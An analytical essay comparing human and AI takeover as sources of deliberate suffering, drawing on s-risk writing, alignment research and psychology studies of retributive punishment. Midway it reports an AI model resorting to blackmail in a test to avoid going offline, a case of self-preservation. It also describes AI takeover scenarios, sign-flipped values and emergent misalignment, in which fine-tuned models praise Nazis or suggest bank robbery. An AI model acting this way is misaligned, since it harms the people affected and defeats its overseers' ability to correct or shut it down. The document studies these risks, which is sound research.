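# Spite, punishment and ideology as suffering risks in AI futures ruled by humans

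## Suffering risks, human takeover and AI takeover

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The idea comes from writers on the long-term future who think it could hold enormous numbers of miserable beings, which they consider worse than human extinction, the usual worst case in their field. Much of their work discusses advanced AI, because whoever or whatever controls it may decide what happens to everyone else for a very long time.

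One argument in this literature is that human rule could produce more deliberate suffering than an AI takeover would. A person or small group that ruled the world through obedient AI might want others to suffer, perhaps because they think their enemies deserve it, because they enjoy cruelty, or because their ideology calls for it. An AI that seized control to pursue a goal unconnected with people would have no such motive.

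### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

An s-risk involves suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far" (Baumann 2017, *S-risk FAQ*, Center for Reducing Suffering). Baumann (2018) explains in *A typology of s-risks* that it would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Even the meat industry, which killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020 according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, does not meet this threshold. A dictator who tortured millions of people for decades would also fall far short of it.

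Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Factory farming is an example, though it is too small to count as an s-risk. Farmers want to produce meat cheaply, and miserable conditions happen to be the cheapest way to do it. A much larger example might be an AI that runs detailed simulations of people to predict their behaviour, if the simulated people can feel anything. Natural suffering happens without any powerful agent causing it. Wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another, and the same might be happening on many planets.

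Deliberate suffering is suffering that someone causes because they want it to occur. A court that burns a heretic at the stake, when beheading would kill just as surely, wants the heretic to suffer. Baumann uses the term "agential", which is slightly broader because it includes suffering from threats. If one power threatens to do something horrific unless a rival yields, and carries out the threat when the rival refuses, the resulting suffering is agential. It is not deliberate in the sense used here, because the side that made the threat hoped never to carry it out.

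"Incidental" describes the motive behind suffering, not its severity or whether anyone is to blame. DiGiovanni classes most of the suffering under slavery as incidental, with the exception of corporal punishment, because slaveholders wanted labour and did not care how it harmed the people who did it. A comparison of deliberate suffering therefore leaves out a great deal that matters morally. The only reason to make it separately is that indifference and malice respond differently when circumstances change.

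### The two takeovers

In an AI takeover, a misaligned AI gains lasting control of the world against the wishes of humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the standard example on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which the AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. Such an AI might kill everyone because people are in the way or because it could use the resources that keep them alive for something else. It would not care whether they suffered. DiGiovanni says more generally that most goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering. There are exceptions, such as when a training error reverses an AI's goal of reducing suffering.

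In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of the world. They might be a head of state, a group of military officers, or the executives of an AI company. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a handful of people in the past could not do much harm unless they controlled a state. A state depends on soldiers, police and clerks, who may stall or refuse orders. If AI could do their work, a ruler would no longer need them.

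This second scenario requires an AI that obeys. The technical name for this property is intent alignment. The usual definition comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), under which an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. If H prefers oranges but the assistant buys apples, believing that H likes them, the assistant is still aligned, because the definition concerns what the assistant is trying to do, not how well it turns out.

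The definition puts no condition on what H wants. An assistant who tries their hardest to help a kind employer is aligned, and so is one who tries their hardest to help a tyrant arrest and torture people. Christiano kept the definition narrow on purpose, because working out which thing is right is a separate problem that can remain unsolved even when an AI is fully aligned in this sense. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore remarks that an AI aligned with Stalin would probably not bring about utopia. DiGiovanni points out that progress on alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but could also give malevolent people a powerful technology that obeys them.

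Developers do not have to build AI that obeys every order. They can train a model on principles of its own, as Anthropic does with Claude, so that it refuses some orders no matter who gives them. This would help if decent people choose the principles, but a ruler who controls the training can choose different ones. Still, the human-takeover scenario assumes that the AI would carry out the ruler's cruelty. An AI that helped with a coup and then refused to torture anyone would not change the ruler's wishes, but it would take away the means of acting on them. The more likely such an AI is, the weaker the case that human rule would bring mass cruelty.

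### Instrumental and terminal motives

Suppose a ruler learns of a plot and orders the police to torture a captured plotter until the prisoner names the others. The suffering is deliberate because the ruler wants the pain to occur, but the ruler wants it only to get the names. If the prisoner talked at once, or if intercepted messages supplied the same names, the reason for the torture would be gone. The ruler has an instrumental motive, which is a reason to harm someone as a means to something else, such as safety or wealth.

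Now suppose the ruler knows the police have caught every plotter, so there is nothing left to find out. The prisoners are in a secret cell, so their treatment frightens nobody else into obedience. The ruler has the torture continue anyway. The ruler now has a terminal motive, which is a wish for the harm itself rather than for anything it achieves.

(The secret cell matters. Without it, one could always say that the ruler was making an example of the prisoners.)

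In the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng, torture served to extract information, to deter and to control. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges these purposes but adds that the suffering often seemed more intense and widespread than they required, which suggests that a wish to punish was also at work. That seems plausible, but excess cruelty is weak evidence of what any particular ruler wanted. Guards who fear for their own safety, or who compete to look zealous, can also be crueler than the regime needs, even if no one at the top wants cruelty for its own sake.

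A ruler's motive for causing suffering makes no difference to the victim, but it affects what the ruler will do once technology has removed the practical limits on rule. A ruler with complete surveillance does not need to torture anybody for names, and one with machines that produce everything does not need forced labour. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, counts this as a reason for some hope about human rulers. But if the motive is terminal, meaning that the ruler wants certain people's suffering for its own sake, better technology is no reason to stop, and it removes obstacles such as the cost of guards and the deaths of victims.

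*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that intentional harm would plausibly become the main source of harm in a civilisation with enormous control over the universe. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people have become better at controlling their surroundings. If that trend continues, outcomes will depend less on accidents and natural processes and more on what the powerful want.

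The trend in human deaths is real, but factory farming makes it hard to extrapolate. After decades of rapid technical progress, the meat industry kills several times as many land animals each year as it did in 1970. Better technology reduces incidental suffering when somebody with power minds the suffering enough to pay for the alternative, and nobody can guarantee that future rulers, human or artificial, will mind. We therefore can't conclude that deliberate harm will outweigh incidental harm. To compare human and AI takeovers, it is enough that as technology improves, the amount of deliberate suffering depends less on what a ruler can do and more on what the ruler wants for its own sake.

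### Digital minds

Many of the possible victims in this literature are digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. This includes simulated human brains and AI systems that learned from data, but not a program that writes convincingly about pain and feels nothing.

Nobody knows whether digital minds can exist. In support of the possibility, Baumann offers a standard thought experiment in which the neurons of a living brain are replaced, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. Many people find it hard to say at what point the brain would stop feeling. But this is an intuition, and a sceptic can answer that a system may keep behaving in the same way after the experience has gone.

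In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, about digital minds. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that they would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already thought the subject important. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, denies outright that AIs feel, experience or suffer. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, but do not dismiss artificial consciousness. The s-risk argument is compatible with both views of present systems, because it requires only that someone could one day build a computer system that suffers.

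If digital minds can suffer, the main reason to count them among the possible victims is how many there could be. There are about eight billion people, and each needs food and eventually dies. Whoever controls the hardware could copy a digital mind and keep every copy running for as long as the hardware lasts. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then to estimate how fast such minds would multiply. The median answer was that within five years of the first one's creation, their combined capacity for good and bad experience could equal that of a billion humans.

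The argument about takeovers usually assumes that digital minds can suffer. If they cannot, a cruel ruler could cause much less suffering, and would need an immense biological population or a very long reign to reach the scale of an s-risk. The comparison between human and AI rulers would still hold, because it depends on what each would want to do to whatever victims there are.

### The question

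Given that a takeover happens, which kind leads to more deliberate suffering? Write *D* for the amount of deliberate suffering, *H* for a human takeover and *A* for an AI takeover. The question is whether

E[*D* | *H*] > E[*D* | *A*],

where E[*D* | *H*] is the expected amount of deliberate suffering if a human takeover occurs, that is, the average over all the ways it might go, with each weighted by its probability.

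An average like this can be very different from the typical case. Suppose that ninety-nine out of a hundred human takeovers led to no deliberate suffering, and the other one led to the torment of a billion beings. The expected number of victims would be ten million per takeover. People who worry about human rule can therefore agree that most people who seized the world would not use it to torture anyone. Their case depends on how bad the exceptions would be, and on how common they are among people who seek that much power.

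The comparison above covers how much deliberate suffering each kind of takeover would bring, but not how likely each is. Someone deciding which danger to work on needs to know both. If a human takeover would bring ten times as much deliberate suffering on average, but an AI takeover were twenty times as likely, AI takeover would account for twice as much expected deliberate suffering.

The answer also doesn't settle which takeover would be worse overall, the wider question in Davidson's article for Forethought. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* separates s-risks from existential risks, which are events that wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. It gives an empty universe as an example of an existential catastrophe that is not an s-risk. An AI that killed everyone quickly and filled space with paperclips would be another example, because it would destroy the whole value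 of the human future without deliberately causing suffering. A human ruler who tormented a million enemies and let everyone else live well would cause far more deliberate suffering but probably a far smaller loss. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures against one may make another more likely.

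An indifferent AI that ran trillions of simulations without checking whether anyone inside them was in pain might cause more total suffering than any human tyrant, though none of it would be deliberate.

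## Why people who care about others can be more dangerous than an indifferent AI

An agent can want someone to suffer only if it cares whether that person does well or badly. People routinely care about each other in this sense, but an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would not.

### A model with weights

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by

*U* = *G* + *w*₁*W*₁ + *w*₂*W*₂ + …

Here *G* measures how well the agent's own projects are going, such as building palaces or making paperclips. *W*₁ is the welfare of one person, *W*₂ that of another, and so on. Welfare is positive for a good life, negative for a life of suffering and zero for someone who is dead. Each *w* is the weight the agent gives to one person's welfare for its own sake. The weight is positive if the agent cares about the person, zero if it is indifferent and negative if it hates them.

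Suppose the agent has a prisoner and can keep him in comfort, torture him or kill him. Comfort gives the prisoner a welfare of 10, and torture gives −10. Either one reduces *G* by 1 unit, because a living prisoner needs food and a cell. Killing him leaves *G* unchanged. These invented figures give the following values of *U*.

| Weight on the prisoner | Comfort | Death | Torture | The agent chooses |
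|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4 | 0 | −6 | comfort |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | death |
| −0.5 | −6 | 0 | 4 | torture |

An indifferent agent would kill a prisoner to save food, but an agent that hates the prisoner would use resources to keep them alive, because a dead prisoner can't suffer.

With these numbers, the agent kills whenever its weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If keeping a prisoner took a thousandth of the resources, that range would shrink to between −0.0001 and 0.0001. So when resources are abundant, even a roughly indifferent agent may not kill. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter guessed that killing all humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. If that is right, a tiny amount of care might be enough for an AI to spare people, and a tiny amount of hatred might be enough for it to torment them, if tormenting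 people takes about as few resources as housing them.

The argument that human rule is the greater danger, as far as deliberate suffering goes, then runs like this:

1. A ruler will spend resources on making people suffer, for no further purpose, only if the ruler gives some of them a negative weight.
2. Many people give a negative weight to somebody.
3. People who seize the world are at least as likely as anyone else to do so.
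4. A misaligned AI that seized the world would probably have goals unconnected with people, and so would give everyone a weight of about zero.
5. The rare cases in which an AI does hate people are not so much worse than human cruelty that they make up for being rare.
6. Therefore a human takeover leads, in expectation, to more deliberate suffering than an AI takeover.

The first premise follows from the model. The next two are about human psychology, and the claim that many people have negative weights needs qualifying. An unconditional wish to do serious harm to others is rare in humans, according to Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). The wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is widespread, and hostility towards outsiders is also more common than hostility towards everyone. People's weights therefore depend on the target, and one person can have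 both strongly positive and strongly negative weights. For example, a father's love for his daughter may make him want her murderer to suffer.

### Davidson's essay and the replies

Tom Davidson compared human and AI takeovers, asking which would be worse overall, in a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that he later revised for Forethought. He expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still learn from experience that selfishness can benefit them. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward. They can monitor an AI's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than any society monitors its members, and they put a lot of effort into rewarding kindness and honesty.

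Davidson worries that this advantage will shrink. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as programming, that reward whatever gets the job done. Such training might produce an AI that cares about clear plans, tidy code and steady progress, and would do little of value with the universe.

We should compare the people and AIs that would seize power, rather than the average person and the average AI. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves, and some invented numbers show the effect. Let human moral quality have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let AI quality have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows how AI values will turn out. Suppose that anyone or anything scoring below −2 seizes power if it can. The humans below that line average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, so the AIs that take over are worse than the humans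 who do, even though AIs are better on average.

He then weakens this argument himself. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals.

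Davidson thinks that a person who seizes control of the world for a small group is likely to be self-obsessed and high in dark traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, which could lead to sadism and revenge. He thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do "literally evil things", because an AI with alien values would have no interest in doing them and developers will try not to reward such traits in AIs. Overall, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

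The two reasons are hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Davidson doubts that AIs will have alien values. He expects them to share human concepts and to pursue goals that people would recognise and mostly approve of. But an AI like that cares what happens to people, so its lack of sadism has to come from training rather than from alien indifference. In the scenario under discussion, training has already failed in at least one important way. Someone who expects AI values to be alien has less reason to hope for a good future under AI rule, but a better reason to expect that it would not involve torture.

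Several readers of the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay thought human takeover would still be better in expectation. A former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, recalled that various people had considered the question before and reached that conclusion. This reader thought Davidson's arguments also supported it, though with significant uncertainty. Another reader argued that neural networks that learn by trial and error routinely end up with goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. This reader added that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many of the goals an AI might end up with would lead to extinction as a side effect.

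Someone objected that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler looked after his inner circle, but he also needed other people's cooperation, and with machines to replace them he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The reply was that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want is from other people. Whether they want love or want everyone "cowering in fear", they need other people to be alive. The reply added that things can improve later as long as people survive.

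A ruler who needs other people around for emotional reasons is less likely to wipe them out, and I think this is a good reply about extinction. But the same needs make the ruler more likely to want to control how people feel, which raises the risk of deliberate suffering. The reader who made the point about extinction thought that almost nothing else was as bad, but made an exception for endless torture in simulations.

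### How training could make an AI spiteful

The premise that AI would be indifferent to humans goes mostly unchallenged in the replies, and it is a common assumption about AI takeover. Rodriguez reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to cause human extinction by default, though not out of hatred. But an AI gets its goals from training, and training could produce hatred in several ways.

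Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. That covers a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and hostility to a particular group, so in the model it means any negative weight. (It is slightly broader than wanting suffering. An agent can frustrate most of a person's preferences by killing them painlessly.)

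Competition is the simplest route to spite. Suppose a developer trains two agents together and keeps whichever scores higher. Agent A has 10 points and agent B has 12. If A gives up 3 points to destroy 6 of B's, A wins by 7 to 6, although both end up with fewer points. Over many rounds, this selection favours agents that harm their rivals, and some of them may come to want the harm for its own sake. Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents on their absolute scores instead, so that A's attack would only lower its own result.

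Spite can also benefit an agent by making its threats credible. Rivals are more likely to give in to an agent's demands if they believe it will fight even when fighting would ruin it, and this is easy to believe of an agent that enjoys hurting its opponents.

Threats of punishment can also be dangerous when they deter every betrayal during training. If agents all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, nobody betrays anybody and nobody carries out the punishment. Training then can't correct the punishment's harshness, and the agents could leave training with a disposition to extreme vengeance that no developer has seen in action.

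All this is theoretical, and it depends on how developers train their systems. Macé and colleagues suggest easy precautions, such as using fewer zero-sum games and filtering out examples of vengeful human behavior, but they are not confident that these would work on an AI that ends up misaligned. To affect such an AI, developers would have to influence its motives early in training, and that influence would have to carry over into its final goals.

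### Malice learned from human text

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty. Developers then train them to behave as helpful assistants. Experiments since 2025 have shown that it can take very little to bring out nastier behavior.

Jan Betley and colleagues gave a finished model extra training on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts its discovery.

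*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A model that imitates bad answers might pick up malice from hints in the text, but a score contains no such hints. They therefore suspect that training brings out something the model has already learned.

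To find what controlled the bad behaviour, researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature that controlled it most strongly responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in a normal model made its answers malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the malice.

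The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies AI personas because of s-risks. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the group says that if AIs end up misaligned, it would rather they were indifferent to people than malicious, and it names sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness as traits to watch for. It thinks of a persona as a set of traits that occur together in human writing, so training an AI to have one trait can also produce the others. A comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* similarly warns that dark traits tend to occur together in people, so a spiteful AI may also turn out to be sadistic or psychopathic.

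Other researchers doubt that the model switches to an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before the extra training to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the later answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and training data. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misbehaviour by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions.

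If Li and colleagues are right, a little bad data is unlikely to make an AI consistently sadistic. But inconsistent malice is harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues showed that after common remedies, a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

These experiments undermine the idea that an AI built from human text starts out with a weight of zero on everyone. They are much weaker evidence that it would start with a negative weight. The tests score written answers, and many of the bad answers, such as the advice to rob a bank, show disregard for people more than a wish to see them suffer. Hatred, as the model defines it, would mean giving something up to hurt somebody. The effect is also easy to reverse in simple cases. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 120 examples of secure code. And an AI capable of taking over the world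 might have had so much further training that its motives no longer resembled any human character, a possibility the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts in *A Case for Model Persona Research*.

### Almost getting human values right

Developers who try to make an AI care about people could also accidentally make one that works against them. Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks at Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss. In his extreme example, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with the things people most want to avoid.

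In the weight model, the error turns every *w* into −*w*. An AI that cared about everyone now hates them. A paperclip maximiser is unaffected because its weights are all zero. The error therefore endangers only people the AI was supposed to care about.

Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Developers could guard against it with independent checks, and an AI that tormented people during testing would be easy to notice. His milder example is an AI that tries to create happy minds, gets the design slightly wrong, and fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression or anxiety. That suffering would be a side effect, and much less intense than if the AI were trying to cause it.

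Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research improves. An AI's goals would have nothing to do with people if there were no research, and would be right if the research were perfect, so the danger is in between. One of the replies to Davidson gives more reason to worry about near misses. If alignment work determines whether humans or an AI take over, the AI takeovers to consider are the ones where developers only just failed, and in those the AI is more likely to have kept some human values. Tomasik has no firm view on whether near misses are worse overall than complete failures.

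### Suffering without hatred

An AI completely indifferent to everyone could still cause vast incidental suffering, for example by experimenting on digital minds. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik gave rough figures for this suffering, stressing that he had made them up. He assigned a rogue AI 80 units of suffering from experiments and other scientific investigations, and 20 from suffering in parts of its own machinery. He assigned an AI with human-inspired values 60 and 30, because human empathy might lead to gentler experiments but human projects might need more sentient machinery.

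Tomasik gave sadists with access to computing power 15 units, and made no entry for sadism under the rogue AI. He gave 100 to intrinsically valued simulations, such as violent games with conscious monsters. All his entries, including speculative ones about new physics, add up to about 210 units for the rogue AI and 228 for the human-inspired one. Without the sadists, the second total would be 213. So he agreed that humans were more likely to be cruel on purpose, but cruelty was a small part of his total.

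Even an indifferent agent can threaten to torture people if it is dealing with someone who cares about them, and it may carry out the threat to keep its reputation. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid going offline, and Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. An AI with secure control of the world would have few rivals to threaten, so the danger is greater while several powers are still competing, or if the AI later meets another civilisation.

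### An example with invented figures

To see how these possibilities combine, suppose that deliberate cruelty, if it happens, causes 100 units of suffering, and that incidental suffering, if it happens, amounts to 20. This example uses invented figures and leaves out threats.

| | Deliberate suffering | Incidental suffering | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ruler | 3% × 100 = 3 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 5 |
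| AI | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 4.1 |
| AI, with a higher incidental risk | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 6.1 |

In the first two rows, the human ruler causes thirty times as much deliberate suffering as the AI, and more suffering in total. Raising the AI's chance of causing incidental suffering from 20% to 30% makes the AI worse overall, with the tipping point at 24.5%, but doesn't change the amount of deliberate suffering. Someone who thinks an AI would be careless with digital minds can therefore prefer human rule and still agree that humans are more likely to torture.

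If training made the AI ten times as likely to be malicious, raising the chance to 1%, the deliberate suffering it would be expected to cause would rise to 1 unit and the total to 5, the same total as for the human ruler. The AI would still be expected to cause only a third as much deliberate suffering as the human, and would match the human only if it were equally likely to be cruel.

That holds only if cruelty is equally bad in both cases. A human ruler may hate some people and love others, while an AI with its values reversed would try to make everyone suffer as much as possible. If that outcome involved 3,000 units of suffering instead of 100, a 0.1% chance of it would raise the AI's expected deliberate suffering to 3 units, the same as the human ruler's.

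## The wish to see wrongdoers suffer

People who would never hurt a stranger may still want a murderer to suffer, and may think it wrong to let him off. This wish is probably the most common motive for deliberately causing suffering, and it is the one a ruler could most easily defend in public.

### Retribution and other reasons to punish

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014) contrasts it with consequentialist views, which hold that punishment is worthwhile only if it does some good later. Punishment might deter the offender or other people from committing the same crime, incapacitate the offender through prison or exile so that he can't offend again, or reform him so that he no longer wants to.

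Suppose a judge discovers that a 90-year-old man, now paralysed and full of remorse, committed a murder sixty years ago. Nobody else knows or ever will. Punishing him would deter nobody, and he doesn't need to be restrained or reformed. A consequentialist has no reason to punish him, but a retributivist does.

The two views also disagree about how much to punish. Immanuel Kant wanted punishment to match a criminal's "internal wickedness", while Jeremy Bentham wanted it to outweigh what the criminal gains from the crime. If a $100 fine deters thieves when the police catch all of them, the fine has to be about $1,000 when they catch one in ten. A retributivist would not raise the fine for this reason, because what a thief deserves doesn't depend on how many others get away.

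Retributivism therefore limits punishment as well as justifying it. It forbids punishing innocent people, or punishing guilty people more than they deserve, however useful that might be. A retributivist can consistently oppose all torture. The psychological drive to see people suffer is less principled. Someone can want an enemy to suffer without any theory of desert, and someone who rejects retributivism on principle may still want the person who burgled their home to suffer.

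### What people punish for

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, used these disagreements to find out what ordinary people care about. In the first of three studies, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. The researchers varied how blameworthy the criminal was. Some students read about an embezzler and others about a man who dumped toxic waste to raise his profits, or the embezzler either sent the money to underpaid factory workers or spent it on high living and gambling debts. The researchers also varied what matters for deterrence, namely how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. These were the average punishments on a scale from 1 to 7:

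| | Less blameworthy criminal | More blameworthy criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker case for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Stronger case for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Blame raised the recommended sentence from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The case for deterrence had no significant effect.

A second study, with 329 students, found that they had noticed the facts about detection and publicity but still ignored them when choosing a sentence. The researchers then asked 96 of these students to sentence the criminal again, once to give what the criminal deserved and once to deter crime. Their original sentences had averaged 3.8. The average was 3.7 when they aimed for what was deserved and 4.8 when they aimed to deter, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. So the students seem to have been thinking about what the criminal deserved all along. But this aim also produced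 the milder sentences, so a ruler who sincerely wanted to deter might be harsher than one who wanted only to give people what they deserve.

In the third study, 351 students decided how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention, by 5.5 to 4.2 on a 7-point scale. But they put more effort into prevention when the embezzler was selfish, and not when the crime was harder to detect.

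Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, studied what people want to know before they pass sentence. He gave 42 students five chances to choose a category of information about a crime (Jarrett 2006, *An eye for an eye…*). On the first choice, 97% picked something relevant to retribution, such as how much harm the criminal had done, as did 64% on the second and 57% on the third (Philosophical Disquisitions). Incapacitation explains punishment no better than deterrence does. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson found that sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but not with the risk that the offender would do it again.

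The participants in these studies were mostly American students passing imaginary sentences, and the results may depend on how researchers describe the crime. In *Is It All About Retribution?*, Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig (2020) ran two experiments, with 291 and 366 participants, about a burglary. Everyone read the same basic facts, then a paragraph that focused on the crime, the burglar or the worried neighbourhood, and their goals in punishing shifted with that focus. People seem to default to retribution when the crime is the most vivid thing they know about, but they can pursue other goals when something draws their attention to those goals.

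### Paying to punish

Choosing a sentence on paper costs nothing, so economists have tested whether people will give up money to punish, often with a public goods game. For example, four players might each start with a dollar and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter adds 40% and divides the total equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets back only 35 cents of it, so each player earns more by keeping the money. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with $1.40.

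In a public goods game, a player who keeps their money while the others contribute is a free rider. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone fell short of the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Cooperation flourishes in such games when players can punish and breaks down when they can't. Anger at free riders seems to move people to punish.

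de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, scanned men's brains while they decided whether to punish. Player A could send 10 units of money to player B. The experimenter quadrupled the gift, which left B with 50 units, and B could return half or keep everything. If B kept it all, A had a minute to decide on a punishment. Each punishment point usually cost A one unit and B two. Of the 14 men in the analysis, 12 paid to punish, and all 14 punished when it was free. When a random device had made B's choice, only three did, and only a little.

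The caudate nucleus, a brain region that helps process rewards, was more active when the men wanted to punish and could do real damage than when the punishment was symbolic or B wasn't to blame. Eleven men imposed the maximum punishment when it was free. Among them, those with more caudate activity spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. De Quervain and his co-workers concluded that the activity reflects the satisfaction people expect from punishing.

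That conclusion is plausible, but the sample is tiny and brain activity is hard to interpret. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, point out that this region also responds when people anticipate distant benefits, so the men may have been looking forward to B behaving better in the future. It sometimes responds to unpleasant events too.

Their own experiment rules out teaching someone a lesson as a motive for punishment. In Zurich, 111 men each played 54 one-off games with different partners. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, who received a multiple of that amount. The trustee returned half, a quarter or nothing to one of them, and a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by two francs for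 every franc spent.

In some games the trustee would get a message about the punishment. In others the trustee would never learn of it, and couldn't work it out from the final payment. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this. They still spent more on punishing trustees who had cheated them than on punishing fair ones. The standardised effect of unfairness on spending was 0.74 when the punishment was hidden and 0.99 when it was open. They also punished less when a computer had chosen the same unfair split, so envy of the trustee's larger payoff can't fully explain the result. (A few punished trustees who had been fair, which looks more like spite.)

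People still pay for this laboratory version of torture in a secret cell, so they want it at least partly for its own sake. But the stakes were a few francs and the victims lost only money, and wanting a cheat to lose money is very different from wanting him to be in severe pain.

The punishers in Crockett and colleagues' study rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 out of 5 and retribution at 1.75. Their ratings for retribution had almost no correlation (0.017) with how much they had spent on it. If people are this bad at reporting why they took a few francs from a stranger, a ruler's claim to punish only for public order is very weak evidence of the ruler's motives.

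### Why a taste for revenge could evolve

A thief can take something worth 5 units from you. If you retaliate, you lose another 3 units and the thief loses 10, but you don't get your property back. Retaliating would only increase your total loss from 5 to 8, so a calculating victim does nothing, and a thief who knows this will steal.

Now suppose you want the thief to suffer. In the weight model, retaliation becomes attractive once your weight on the thief's welfare falls below −0.3, because 10 units of harm to the thief then count for more than the 3 you give up. The thief expects to gain 5 and lose 10 by stealing, so leaves you alone, and you keep your property without having to retaliate. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) gives a similar evolutionary explanation, in which natural selection favoured people who wanted both to punish those who wronged them and to see them suffer from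 the punishment.

There is some evidence that punishment evolved for self-defence. Krasnow et al. (2016) found that when people don't know how someone will treat them, they take that person's mistreatment of others as a sign that they may be mistreated too, and punish on that basis. When they do know, they base their punishment on how the person treats them.

A taste for revenge can protect people only if it persists when revenge is pointless, as it always is after a theft has happened. Evolution could therefore produce a desire for the offender to suffer, whatever the suffering achieves, much as people who have eaten enough still want dessert. Buhler quotes a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), who note that people take revenge in games on partners they will never meet again. They add that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do, which would be odd if they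 took revenge for protection.

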